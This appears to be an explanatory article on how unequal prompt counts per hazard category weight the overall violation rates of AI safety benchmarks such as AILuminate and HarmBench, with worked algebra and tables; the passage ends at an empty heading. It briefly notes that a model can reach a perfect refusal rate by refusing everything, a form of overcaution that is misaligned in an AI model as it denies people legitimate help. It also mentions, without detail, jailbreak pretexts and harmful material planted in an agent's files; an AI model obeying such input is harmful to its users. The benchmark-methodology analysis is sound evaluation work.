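# How unequal prompt counts weight hazards in AI safety benchmarks

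## What an overall violation rate is

A safety benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of test prompts and a standard for judging the answers. The prompts are meant to draw out material that a model should not produce, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. The benchmark's developers sort the prompts into hazard categories, each covering one class of harmful content. An evaluator gives a model every prompt and counts the answers that break the standard, which are called violations. The overall violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of answers.

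The rate is appealing because it lets someone rank two models without reading any of their answers. But a model may do well in one category and badly in another, and the categories may hold very different numbers of prompts. The overall rate then depends on how the evaluator combines the category results.

### From a prompt to a mark

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of this process for the benchmark of the same name, which comes from the industry nonprofit MLCommons. MLCommons hired outside suppliers to write prompts for twelve hazard categories, among them violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. A supplier writes a prompt about self-harm, for example, for that one category and in the voice of one of two imagined users. The naive user asks for the harmful thing outright, while the "knowledgeable" user tries a simple pretext, such as posing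 as an AI safety researcher. Neither is an expert attacker who adapts to what the model does. The category label stays attached to the prompt from then on.

Software sends the prompt to the model, stores the answer, and ends the conversation there. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

The stored answer then goes to a judge, a group of language models whose separate verdicts a program combines into one. MLCommons adapted some of these models to the task using sample answers labelled by human raters. Three raters labelled each answer, and the majority decided. The verdict depends on the answer, even when the prompt is disturbing. For example, AILuminate's standard for self-harm allows a model to describe suicide or give information about it, but forbids answers that enable, encourage or endorse it.

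The verdict on each answer is yes or no. Under the standard, an answer that gives tax advice without a disclaimer is a violation (in the category "specialized advice"), and so is an answer that helps someone make nerve gas. Each adds one to the count. Ghosh and colleagues list a graded scale as a possible improvement for later versions.

Two features of this procedure affect any figure that an evaluator later computes from the marks. The first is that a violation counts under the category for which the supplier wrote the prompt, even if the harm is of another kind. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a defamation prompt yields an answer that contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime, and the violation still counts under defamation.

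The overall rate also depends on the judge. MLCommons tuned AILuminate's judge to miss as few violations as possible, which gives it a high rate of false alarms. Other benchmarks use different thresholds, and the resulting differences can be large. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected answers from 13 open models and scored the same answers with the judges of five benchmarks. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own judge marked about 97% of the answers as unsafe, because it treated almost any reply as a failure. The JailbreakBench judge, which checks for specific harmful detail, marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Violation rates from different judges therefore can't be meaningfully compared without some correction.

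### Two averages of the same marks

Suppose a toy benchmark has 90 prompts about hate and 10 about self-harm. The model answers each prompt once, and nobody disputes how its answers are marked.

| Hazard category | Answers | Violations | Category rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Self-harm | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Both together | 100 | 14 | – |

The category rate is the number of violations in a hazard category divided by the number of answers in that category. This model fails on 10% of hate prompts and 50% of self-harm prompts.

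To get a single figure, an evaluator can throw all the answers together and ignore the categories:

$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{9 + 5}{90 + 10} = 14\%$$

This is the pooled rate, which machine-learning papers also call the micro-average. Or the evaluator can work out the category rates first and take their plain mean:

$$\text{equal-category average} = \frac{10\% + 50\%}{2} = 30\%$$

This is the equal-category average, or macro-average. It is more than twice as high, and it comes from the same fourteen violations.

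Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 14% is the chance that the model's answer was a violation for a prompt drawn at random from all hundred. The 30% is the chance when a coin toss first picks hate or self-harm and the prompt is then drawn at random from that category. The figures differ because the benchmark's builders wrote nine hate prompts for every self-harm prompt, so a random draw from the whole set lands on self-harm only one time in ten.

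Neither number is the chance that a user will meet a harmful answer. Nearly all the prompts in such a benchmark are attempts to get something harmful, whereas most everyday requests are not. Hired writers wrote AILuminate's prompts, which are not claimed to match how often real people make each kind of request. To turn the category rates into a forecast for users, one would need to know how often users make each kind of request.

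The choice of average alone can change which category a developer repairs. Suppose the team behind the toy model has time to repair one category completely before release. Removing all nine hate violations lowers the pooled rate from 14% to 5%, while removing all five self-harm violations lowers it only to 9%, so a team that watches the pooled rate will work on hate. A team that watches the equal-category average will work on self-harm, because repairing that category lowers the average to 5%, while repairing hate lowers it only to 25%.

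### The same construction under other names

Few papers use the words "violation rate". More common are "unsafe rate", "attack success rate" and "refusal rate", and underneath they are the same thing: a yes-or-no mark for every answer, then an average of the marks. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which reports several of these rates side by side, writes the unsafe rate in a form equivalent to

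$$\text{unsafe rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is unsafe}]$$

where $M$ is the number of prompts and the bracketed term equals 1 if the judge finds the answer unsafe and 0 if not. This is a pooled rate. The hazard category appears nowhere in the formula, though the paper also records the category where its judge supplies one, so that it can compute category rates separately.

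For the attack success rate, the mark is 1 when the judge finds that the model has produced the harmful content the attacker wanted. Researchers use this rate mostly for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. For the refusal rate, the mark is 1 when the model declines. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser* detects refusals partly by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that".

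On harmful prompts, a high refusal rate is good and a high violation rate is bad, but the two need not add up to 100%. A model can go along with a dubious request and still produce something harmless, which is neither a refusal nor a violation. A model can also get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the launch article for a safety index from a company that tests AI models, addresses this by combining the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered. Refusals are deliberately given more weight, and the article explains that this is because the harms in question are grave ones that almost everyone condemns.

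An overall violation rate also depends on what the denominator counts. In December 2026 the model-ranking platform Arena published its first safety ranking for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, Arena gave 735 harmful requests to 15 models, five times each, and on average the models complied in about 15% of runs. If a request counts as a failure when a model complies in any of its five runs, the average rises to 28.8%. Compliance also differed by category, at 18.9% for fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks, which the overall 15% does not show.

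People often use rates like these to show that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates frequently fail to support such conclusions, because the rates measure different things or measure their target poorly. Unequal prompt counts can cause this kind of problem. If two models are tested on different mixes of prompts, one can do better in every category but worse overall, which is known as Simpson's paradox.

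### Who uses the single figure

According to MLCommons' current AILuminate page, the benchmarks are meant to guide developers, inform purchasers, and support standards bodies and policymakers. The results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, first shows these readers a single grade for each system, from "Poor" to "Excellent", and keeps the details behind a link. In the version 1.0 results, for example, GPT-4o has a "Good" and the small open model OLMo 7b a "Poor".

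The overall violation rate determines a system's grade. MLCommons divides the system's rate by that of a reference system, built from the two best-scoring small open models. A system earns a "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and a "Poor" if its rate is more than three times the reference rate. An "Excellent" doesn't depend on the reference system and requires a violation rate of about 0.1% or less.

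Ghosh and colleagues are frank about why a single grade exists at all. It is for people without technical training who face a yes-or-no decision: whether to release a system, whether to buy it, whether to permit its use. Someone in that position cannot do much with twelve separate rates until they have settled how to trade one against another. (AILuminate does publish a grade for each hazard too, for those who want to look further.)

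Specialists use the figures in other ways. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes engineers who check that a model is still safe after they have trained it further for a special purpose, teams that evaluate models for procurement, and risk managers who set a baseline and watch for drift from it. For the risk managers, a change in one number over time is the signal to investigate.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that AI companies cite benchmark results in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks, and that independent auditors rely on such results when they advise on deployment. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most consequential general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell object that such rules often don't specify what makes an evaluation valid for a given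 claim, which leaves developers considerable freedom to choose the prompts, judges and reporting methods used to support it. These choices include how to average the results.

Safety does not appear to be a single trait. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and needed three factors to explain most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. If safety were a single trait, so that a model cautious about hate was always equally cautious about weapons, any sensible average would put the models in much the same order. The three factors are not hazard categories, so the finding does not settle how far category rates move together, but it does make it unwise to assume that one number per model loses no information.

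Combining the categories into one number requires deciding how much each counts. The pooled rate weights them by their prompt counts, so in the toy benchmark hate counts nine times as much as self-harm, although nobody has argued that it is nine times as important. The equal-category average treats the two as equally important, which is also a judgement that needs a defence. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. A count of violations includes neither probability nor severity.

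## How prompt counts become weights

In any benchmark whose evaluator pools the answers, as in the toy benchmark, the prompt counts become the weights. A little algebra shows why.

Suppose a benchmark has $K$ hazard categories. A model gives $n_k$ answers in category $k$, and $v_k$ of them are violations, so the category rate is $r_k = v_k / n_k$. Let $N$ be the number of answers in all categories together. Since the violations in a category equal its rate times its number of answers, $v_k = n_k r_k$, the pooled rate becomes

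$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_k v_k}{N} = \frac{\sum_k n_k r_k}{N} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, r_k$$

The fraction $n_k/N$ is the category's share of all answers. It is also the category's share of all prompts if the model answers every prompt equally often. This share is the category's implicit weight, $w_k$. The weights add up to one, so the pooled rate is a weighted average of the category rates. For the toy model, it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%, the same as before.

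An evaluator who divides the number of violations by the number of answers applies these weights without having to choose them, even after discarding the category labels.

The equal-category average is the same sum with $1/K$ in place of every $n_k/N$. One more violation raises the pooled rate by $1/N$, whatever its category. It raises the equal-category average by $1/(K n_k)$, so in the toy benchmark a self-harm violation adds nine times as much as a hate violation. An evaluator can weight all answers equally and also weight all categories equally only if the prompt counts are equal.

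### How far one category can move the total

If the rate in category $k$ falls by one percentage point and nothing else changes, the pooled rate falls by $n_k/N$ points. In the toy benchmark, a one-point drop in the hate rate lowers the pooled rate by 0.9 points, while the same drop in the self-harm rate lowers it by 0.1.

The weights also depend on one another, because they have to add up to one. Suppose the toy benchmark's builders add 100 hate prompts, of the same difficulty as the first 90, and leave self-harm alone. The weight of self-harm drops from 10% to 5%. The same model, still failing on 10% of hate prompts and 50% of self-harm prompts, now has a pooled failure rate of 12% instead of 14%. It looks safer only because the benchmark has more prompts from the category where it was already doing better.

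### When unequal counts matter

Unequal counts do not always distort the total. To see when they do, subtract the equal-category average, written $\bar r$, from the pooled rate:

$$\text{pooled rate} - \bar r = \sum_k \left(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\right) r_k$$

The terms in brackets add up to zero, since both sets of weights add up to one. Subtracting the same constant from every rate therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and $\bar r$ is a convenient constant:

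$$\text{pooled rate} - \bar r = \sum_k \left(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)\left(r_k - \bar r\right) = K \cdot \text{Cov}(w, r)$$

The covariance is the average, over the $K$ categories, of each weight's deviation from the average weight times the matching rate's deviation from the average rate. In the toy benchmark, hate's weight is 0.4 above average and its rate is 20 points below average, while self-harm's weight is 0.4 below average and its rate is 20 points above. Each category contributes −8 points, and the total of −16 is the gap between 14% and 30%.

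The pooled rate is higher than the equal-weight average when the model fails more often in the large categories, and lower when it fails more often in the small ones. If category size and failure rate are uncorrelated, the two averages agree, even if the categories differ greatly in size. Because failure rates vary by model, the averages can agree for one model and differ widely for another on the same prompts.

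It is also useful to have a measure of lopsidedness that depends on the counts alone. One such measure is the effective number of categories:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

The effective number is $K$ when the counts are equal and close to 1 when one category holds nearly all the prompts. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two prompts, drawn at random with replacement, come from the same category. In the toy benchmark that chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, so the effective number is about 1.2, and the pooled rate behaves almost as if the benchmark had one category instead of two.

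The effective number also limits how far apart the two averages can be. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the weights follows from $K_{\text{eff}}$. Working this through gives

$$\text{pooled rate} - \bar r = \rho\,\sigma_r \sqrt{\frac{K}{K_{\text{eff}}} - 1}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between weights and rates, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the category rates. The square root depends only on the prompt counts, so anyone can work it out before testing a model. Since a correlation lies between −1 and 1, the gap can never be larger than $\sigma_r$ times that root.

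Mild imbalance is fairly harmless. For instance, *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) has between 200 and 395 prompts in each of its 11 categories. This gives it 10.3 effective categories and limits the gap to about 0.27 standard deviations of the category rates.

### A benchmark that was mostly about hate

The predecessor of AILuminate was much less balanced. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented it as a proof of concept in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, withheld the names of the 13 models they tested, and warned against using the results to judge any system's safety. The benchmark is no longer current, but they published its counts and some of its rates in enough detail to trace the weights fully.

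| Hazard category | Hand-written fragments | Prompts | Implicit weight | Reference rate | Points added to pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 100 | 2,050 | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| Hate | 100 | 27,250 | 63.2% | 1.3% | 0.82 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 110 | 2,290 | 5.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Non-violent crimes | 120 | 2,530 | 5.9% | 0.7% | 0.04 |
| Sex-related crimes | 100 | 2,050 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.14 |
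| Suicide and self-harm | 90 | 1,810 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| Violent crimes | 105 | 5,110 | 11.9% | 0.5% | 0.06 |
| All | 725 | 43,090 | 100% | – | 1.16 |

The fragments, prompts and reference rates come from Vidgen and colleagues, and the weights and the last column are calculated from them. Hate has 63.2% of the prompts, fifteen times as many as suicide and self-harm. The effective number of categories is 2.3 out of seven.

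Safety experts wrote a similar number of short sentence fragments for each hazard, between 90 and 120. Some fragments describe an activity, such as running an online scam, and others express a viewpoint. Software then put each fragment into a series of templates, so that one activity became a request for instructions ("How do I run an online scam?"), a confession, a statement of intent, a request for approval and so on. There were 32 templates in all. Vidgen and colleagues wanted to cover many kinds of interaction and to test whether a model's behaviour stays consistent when the wording changes.

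The prompt counts were less even than the fragment counts because the software did not treat every hazard alike. Many of the hate prompts had an extra slot for the name of a protected group, and the software produced a separate prompt for each name. Some prompts about violent crimes had a similar slot for terrorist groups and individual terrorists.

The other categories show roughly how much the slots added. Hate, child sexual exploitation and sex-related crimes each started from 75 activities and 25 viewpoints, divided in the same way among the imagined users. The last two ended up with 2,050 prompts each, so hate would presumably have had 2,050 without the slots, instead of 27,250. A similar estimate for violent crimes gives about 2,170 prompts instead of 5,110. Without the slots, the benchmark would have had roughly 15,000 prompts, category weights between 12% and 17%, and 6.9 effective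 categories. The choice of how to vary the wording of hate prompts took away most of the other six hazards' combined weight.

### What the weights did to the rate

The reference rates in the table come from Vidgen and colleagues, who used three open models as candidate references and printed, for each hazard, the rate of whichever candidate did worst. The seven rates may therefore come from different models, and their average may not describe any real model. The rates are still realistic enough to show what the weights do.

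Pooling these rates gives 1.16%, and weighting the categories equally gives 1.09%. The paper's "overall" figure is 1.2%, which fits pooling. It can't be an equal-category average for any one candidate, because each row shows the worst rate of the three, and even if rounding had lowered every rate by 0.05 points, those worst rates would average less than 1.14%, too low to round to 1.2%.

Despite the large weight on hate, the two averages differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point because the hate rate of 1.3% happens to be close to the average of 1.09%. The correlation between weights and rates is only 0.06.

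Exchanging the prompt counts of hate and sex-related crimes, with every rate unchanged, nearly doubles the pooled rate to about 2.2%, while the equal-category average stays at 1.09%. The effective number of categories is still 2.3 because the same seven weights are in use, only attached to different hazards, but the correlation changes to 0.91. With this spread of rates and this set of weights, the two averages can differ by at most about 1.2 points. The gap is far smaller than that in the published benchmark and close to it after the exchange.

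Swapping the two failure rates instead of the prompt counts has the same effect. If a model failed on 3.0% of hate prompts and 1.3% of prompts about sex-related crimes, and otherwise matched the table, its pooled rate on the real benchmark would also be about 2.2%.

The pooled rate gives developers equally lopsided incentives. Eliminating every violation on sex-related crimes, the hazard with by far the highest violation rate, would lower the pooled rate by 0.14 percentage points, while halving the hate rate would lower it by 0.41. Eliminating every self-harm violation would lower it by about as much as reducing the hate rate from 1.3% to 1.24%.

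### How v0.5 kept the weights out of its grades

None of this affected the grades in the v0.5 benchmark, because Vidgen and colleagues did not base them on the pooled rate. They calculated a separate violation rate for each hazard, so the 27,250 hate prompts counted only toward the hate grade. They turned each rate into one of five grades, from "low risk" to "high risk", mostly by comparison with the reference model for that hazard. A system's overall grade was its worst hazard grade, a rule they chose to reduce the danger of overstating its safety.

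Taking the worst grade gives one category all the weight and the others none. Five of the 13 systems were rated "high risk" overall, though only three of them were "high risk" in every category. A developer could improve the other two systems' overall grades only by working on the hazards where they did worst.

Prompt counts still affected precision under this rule. A reference rate of 0.3% on 2,290 prompts about indiscriminate weapons corresponds to about seven violations. To earn the next-best grade, "moderate-low", a system needed a rate no more than half the reference, which meant three violations or fewer. For a system near that limit, a single answer about weapons, among more than 43,000 answers in total, could decide the overall grade. The large number of hate prompts added less precision than it appears to, because they all came from 100 fragments, and a model that refuses a request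 about one group will often refuse the same sentence about another.

The weighting did affect one summary figure, the pooled rate of unsafe answers. Across all 13 systems, the automatic judge marked 27,045 of 560,170 answers as unsafe, or 4.8%, and 63% of all the answers it judged were replies to hate prompts. To avoid sampling in proportion to the counts when they checked the judge, Vidgen and colleagues had human raters label at most ten flagged answers from each combination of system and hazard. Hate therefore supplied 130 of the 660 flagged answers in the check.

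### Equal counts in AILuminate

AILuminate v1.0, the full version that followed, does base its overall grade on a pooled rate, which Ghosh and colleagues call the system's score, $S$. Pooling the v0.5 answers in the same way would have given hate 63% of the weight. AILuminate avoids this through its prompt counts. The official set has 12,000 prompts, with exactly 1,000 for each of the 12 hazards, and so does the practice set that developers use for their own tests. Every hazard therefore has a weight of one twelfth, or 8.3%:

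$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{12} \frac{1{,}000}{12{,}000}\, r_k = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12} r_k$$

The pooled rate and the equal-category average are now equal for every model. The effective number of categories is 12, and a one-point improvement in any hazard improves the pooled rate by 0.083 points.

As a condition of purchase, Ghosh and colleagues required the three companies that wrote most of the prompts to spread them evenly over hazards and over the two kinds of imagined user. Each company supplied about a third of the total. MLCommons now set the number of prompts directly, whereas the v0.5 team had set the number of fragments and let the templates determine the number of prompts.

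Equal weights still allow a weak hazard to disappear into a good total. The top grade, "Excellent", allows violations in 0.1% of answers, which is 12 answers out of 12,000. A system could give all twelve in a single hazard, for a rate of 1.2% there and zero everywhere else, and still qualify. Under the worst-grade rule of v0.5, that one hazard would have decided the result. (AILuminate's separate hazard grades would show the weakness to anyone who looked at them.)

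Equal prompt counts also produce equal weights only if every hazard has the same number of scored answers. Suppose a system's filter returned nothing for half of the prompts about indiscriminate weapons, and an evaluator dropped those prompts from the count. The hazard's weight would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%. If the evaluator instead counted the blank replies as non-violations, the weights would stay equal.

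MLCommons has kept the equal allocation since. Its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which describes version 1.1, lists 1,000 official prompts per hazard in each language, and adds French to English. An official test must include all of them, so a developer can't raise the weight of the hazards its model handles best by leaving out prompts for the others. MLCommons' page for the whole family of benchmarks still lists 12,000 practice and 12,000 private prompts per language across the 12 hazards.

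The newer jailbreak benchmark also multiplies its prompts, as v0.5 did, but without changing the weights. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) applies every attack technique to each of 1,200 AILuminate prompts, so every category's count grows by the same factor and each share $n_k/N$ stays the same. v0.5 changed the weights because it multiplied one category's prompts by about thirteen and most of the others by one.

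Some closely related benchmarks still have unequal counts. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a pilot set for image generators with 486 prompts about sexual content and 288 about violence. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes images, three categories contain most of the prompts.

### Weights inside a category

A category rate is itself a pooled rate. If a category contains several subgroups, such as topics or types of user, and subgroup $j$ of category $k$ has $n_{kj}$ answers and a violation rate of $r_{kj}$, then

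$$r_k = \sum_j \frac{n_{kj}}{n_k}\, r_{kj}$$

Prompt counts weight subgroups within a category the same way they weight categories in the total. A benchmark with equal prompt counts across categories can still have unequal counts across the subgroups within a category.

AILuminate's "specialized advice" hazard covers elections, finance, health and law. Ghosh and colleagues ask prompt writers to balance prompts across hazards and users, but not across topics within a hazard. If the hazard's 1,000 prompts divide evenly, each topic has 250 prompts and 2.1% of the overall weight. If 700 were about health, the category rate would mostly measure medical advice, and a model that gave reckless advice about elections could still do well.

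The v0.5 benchmark shows how large such internal differences can be. Vidgen and colleagues wrote prompts for a typical user, a malicious user and a vulnerable user. In the child sexual exploitation category, 65% of the prompts come from the malicious user and the rest from the typical user. In the hate category, filling in slots for group names multiplied only the malicious user's prompts, which make up 97% of the total. The suicide and self-harm category has no malicious user, and 60% of its prompts come from the vulnerable user.

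These shares affect the comparison between hazards, because Vidgen and colleagues found that many systems gave noticeably more unsafe answers to malicious and vulnerable users than to typical ones. A model that failed on 0.5% of typical prompts and 1.5% of malicious prompts in every hazard would have a category rate of 1.15% for child sexual exploitation and 1.47% for hate. A reader would conclude that the model is weaker on hate, but the rates differ only because a larger share of the hate prompts come from malicious users. Averaging the categories equally would not remove this difference, because it leaves the category rates unchanged.

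An evaluator could also average over the variants of each hand-written fragment before combining the fragments. Each fragment would then count once, however many prompts the software had made from it. Hate has 100 of the 725 fragments, so its weight would be 13.8% instead of 63.2%. The weight of hate therefore depends on whether the evaluator weights prompts, fragments or categories equally.

When the category is the unit, the weights depend on where the benchmark's designers draw the boundaries. MLCommons (2026) makes a related point about its new classification of jailbreak attacks, listing "sampling balance" among the things that category design directly governs. In AILuminate, three of the twelve hazards concern sex (sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content), and together they have 25% of the weight. Specialized advice, which covers four subjects, has 8.3%. If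 the designers had made each subject a separate hazard with 1,000 prompts, there would be 15 hazards. Advice would then have 26.7% of the weight, and the three hazards that concern sex 20%.

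## Whether prompt counts track the importance of a hazard

Weighting hazards by their prompt counts would do no harm if the hazards with the most prompts were also the most important ones. The case against the pooled rate depends on denying this. Set out in steps, it is:

1. The pooled rate weights each hazard category by its number of prompts.
2. The number of prompts in a category depends on how the benchmark's developers collected them.
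3. Developers do not collect prompts in proportion to the importance of the hazards.
4. Therefore the pooled rate does not measure safety weighted by importance.

When an evaluator pools all the answers into one score, hazards with more prompts carry more weight. This weighting can be deliberate. *CIBER* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents that run code, calculates the attack success rate by dividing all successful attacks by all tests, with the stated purpose of giving scenarios with more samples "proportionally greater influence". Someone who chooses this weighting still needs a reason for the sample sizes, since they determine how much each scenario counts.

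The claims about collection need evidence, because people build benchmarks in different ways. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a pooled rate can be close to an importance-weighted one by chance, much as the pooled rate and the equal-category average nearly agreed in MLCommons' v0.5 benchmark.

### An audit of ten older datasets

The most direct evidence comes from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*. They gathered 3,656 prompts from ten earlier safety datasets and had GPT-4 sort them into 44 categories. They built the categories by merging the datasets' own lists and splitting vague entries such as "illegal activities", then read the prompts GPT-4 could not place and revised the list until it needed no more changes.

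An even split would have put 83 prompts in each category. Fraud, computer intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more than that, while self-harm, crimes against animals and violations of personal information had far fewer. Self-harm prompts were about a third as common as fraud prompts. Xie and colleagues object that a failure in an underrepresented category can be just as severe as a failure in a common one.

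The audit describes all ten datasets together, so the larger ones count for more, and nobody reports a violation rate for the combined set. Individual datasets can look different. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the ten, has only five categories, and one of them is suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The finding therefore describes the supply of ready-made prompts more than the weights in any particular benchmark, though later developers draw on that supply.

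Xie and colleagues included ten prompts per category in their own benchmark, or 440 in total, so each category, including self-harm and fraud, has a weight of 2.3%. Nine members of the research group handled about five categories each. They could pick and edit prompts from the sorted older prompts, and they wrote new ones when there were too few, which happened often after they removed duplicates and poor prompts. Only 26 of the final 440 are identical to an older prompt. They also phrased every prompt as a command so that differences between categories would not come from differences in wording.

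### Why the counts come out uneven

Imbalances in older datasets persist because researchers reuse their prompts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on describing a model's internal states in words, uses a test set of 250 harmful requests, 25 in each of ten categories. The researchers merged four well-known datasets and removed duplicates and long prompts. Too few of the remaining prompts involved expert advice or government decision-making, so the researchers filled those two categories from a fifth dataset. Without the quota of 25 requests per category, both would have had very little weight.

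A hazard can also be missing from a benchmark, which gives it a weight of zero in both the pooled rate and the equal-category average. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, compared three leading benchmarks with 45 types of risk they had drawn from government regulations and company policies. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. None covered automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, although regulators in the European Union, the United States and China all address them. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found a similar imbalance in 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which test risks from outside, such as attacks, far more than risks that arise within the agent. They also warn that a benchmark may nominally cover a risk but barely test it.

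Some prompts are easier to produce than others. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 attacks on AI agents, made by planting harmful material in the files around 47 ordinary tasks. Two tasks have 11 attacks each and 19 have only one, because some tasks involve more files and programs where material can be planted. When a language model writes the prompts, as an uncensored one did for the dataset AdvBench, the mix of prompts presumably depends on what the model tends to produce when asked for harmful requests.

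Filtering then removes more prompts from some categories than from others. Xie and colleagues excluded prompts that a model could answer safely, such as a question about why humanity should not be eliminated. A rule like this probably removes few prompts from a category such as malware, where most requests are openly harmful, and more from one where the harm depends on context. Removing duplicates cuts the most prompts from categories where many repeat the same idea.

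A hazard also gets more prompts when it is divided into more narrow risks. Zeng and colleagues wrote between five and ten basic prompts for each of 314 narrow risks. Privacy seems to have 72 of these risks and discrimination 60, together about 42% of the total. The lists of privacy and discrimination risks are long because they combine kinds of misconduct with types of personal data or with protected groups. Someone could subdivide self-harm just as finely, by method and by type of victim.

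Finally, the law limits what developers can collect. Most countries ban making or keeping sexual images of children, so developers can hardly use them to test an image model. Text is less of a problem. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, took 68 harmful prompts from a large log of real chatbot conversations, and 17 of them concerned child sexual exploitation, more than any other category.

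### Counts in recent benchmarks

Many developers now set the number of prompts per category themselves. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of Kazakh prompts, has 506 to 562 per category. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents a benchmark with 110 prompts for each of ten kinds of medical misuse. The safety tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) use 100 conversations per harm category, 60 with a single request and 40 with several.

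Other benchmarks divide their prompts less evenly among hazards. HarmBench (2024) is still in use, and *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives results for 300 of its items in six categories. *ICAT* (2026), which tests whether video-generating models predict physical accidents, has far more cases about fire than about radiation.

| Benchmark | Grouping | Largest share | Smallest share | Effective number of groups |
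|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KZ-SafetyPrompts* | 11 hazards | 9.8% | 8.9% | 11.0 |
| *AlbanianLLMSafety* | 11 hazards | 13.4% (self-harm) | 6.8% (three hazards) | 10.3 |
| HarmBench, 300 items | 6 hazards | 22.3% (cybercrime) | 7.3% (miscellaneous) | 5.2 |
| *ICAT* | 7 physical hazards | 32.0% (heat and fire) | 3.0% (laser and radiation) | 4.8 |
| SkillSafetyBench | 6 risk domains | 17.4% | 16.1% | 6.0 |
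| SkillSafetyBench | 8 attack classes | 27.1% (bias manipulation) | 2.6% (data destruction) | 5.5 |
| Medical misuse | 10 hazards | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Medical misuse | 4 severity levels | 41.0% (critical) | 3.4% (low) | 2.8 |

The shares and effective numbers follow from the published counts. None of the hazard groupings is as lopsided as v0.5, which had 2.3 effective categories out of seven. These benchmarks are not a random sample, so they can't show how common imbalance is, but they do show that the premise about collection applies more strongly to some benchmarks than to others. The Kazakh set has nearly equal counts by design. ICAT states that its counts reflect the source pool and construction choices, "not real-world incident frequencies".

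Even a moderate imbalance in prompt counts can change a model's overall compliance rate. In the HarmBench table, the version of Mistral-Large labeled "Helpful" complied with 35.0% of all 300 requests, but the mean of its six category rates is 30.2%. Most of the gap comes from misinformation, which has 65 requests and a compliance rate of 72.3%. Harassment has only 25 requests and a rate of 4.0%. The overall rate therefore gives misinformation 2.6 times the weight of harassment, although nothing about the two hazards justifies that difference.

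Self-harm, the standard example of a neglected hazard, is the largest category in AlbanianLLMSafety, with 395 prompts. A hazard that has few prompts in one benchmark can have many in another, so an evaluator has to check the counts in the benchmark they are using.

### What importance could mean

Whether prompt counts track a hazard's importance depends on what makes a hazard important. It might be frequency (how often people make requests involving the hazard), severity (how bad the result is when a model complies), or breadth (how many distinct forms the hazard takes). Self-harm, for example, ranks very differently on each of these measures.

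Self-harm is a minor hazard by frequency. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes estimates from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Self-harm accounts for an estimated 0.05% of queries in WildChat, hate for 0.14%, violence and extremism for 0.79%, and sexual content for 5.93%. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts covering these four hazards in the same proportions would have about 858 prompts on sexual content and seven on self-harm.

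Self-harm is among the most severe hazards, since a bad answer can contribute to a death. If a model fails equally often on requests about self-harm and requests for sexual content, sexual content produces about 120 times as many violations. Self-harm still accounts for more of the expected harm if its average violation is more than 120 times as bad. Many people would say that it is, at least when they compare help with a suicide to an explicit story.

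By breadth, self-harm ranks somewhere in between, though its breadth depends on how a benchmark divides it into categories. SORRY-Bench covers physical and psychological self-harm in one of its 44 categories. The medical misuse benchmark has ten categories, including one for deliberate overdose and another for euthanasia and suicide.

A single set of prompt counts can't match all of these meanings of importance at once. A developer who uses importance to defend unequal counts therefore has to say which meaning they intend and show that the counts fit it.

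### Whether the counts follow frequency

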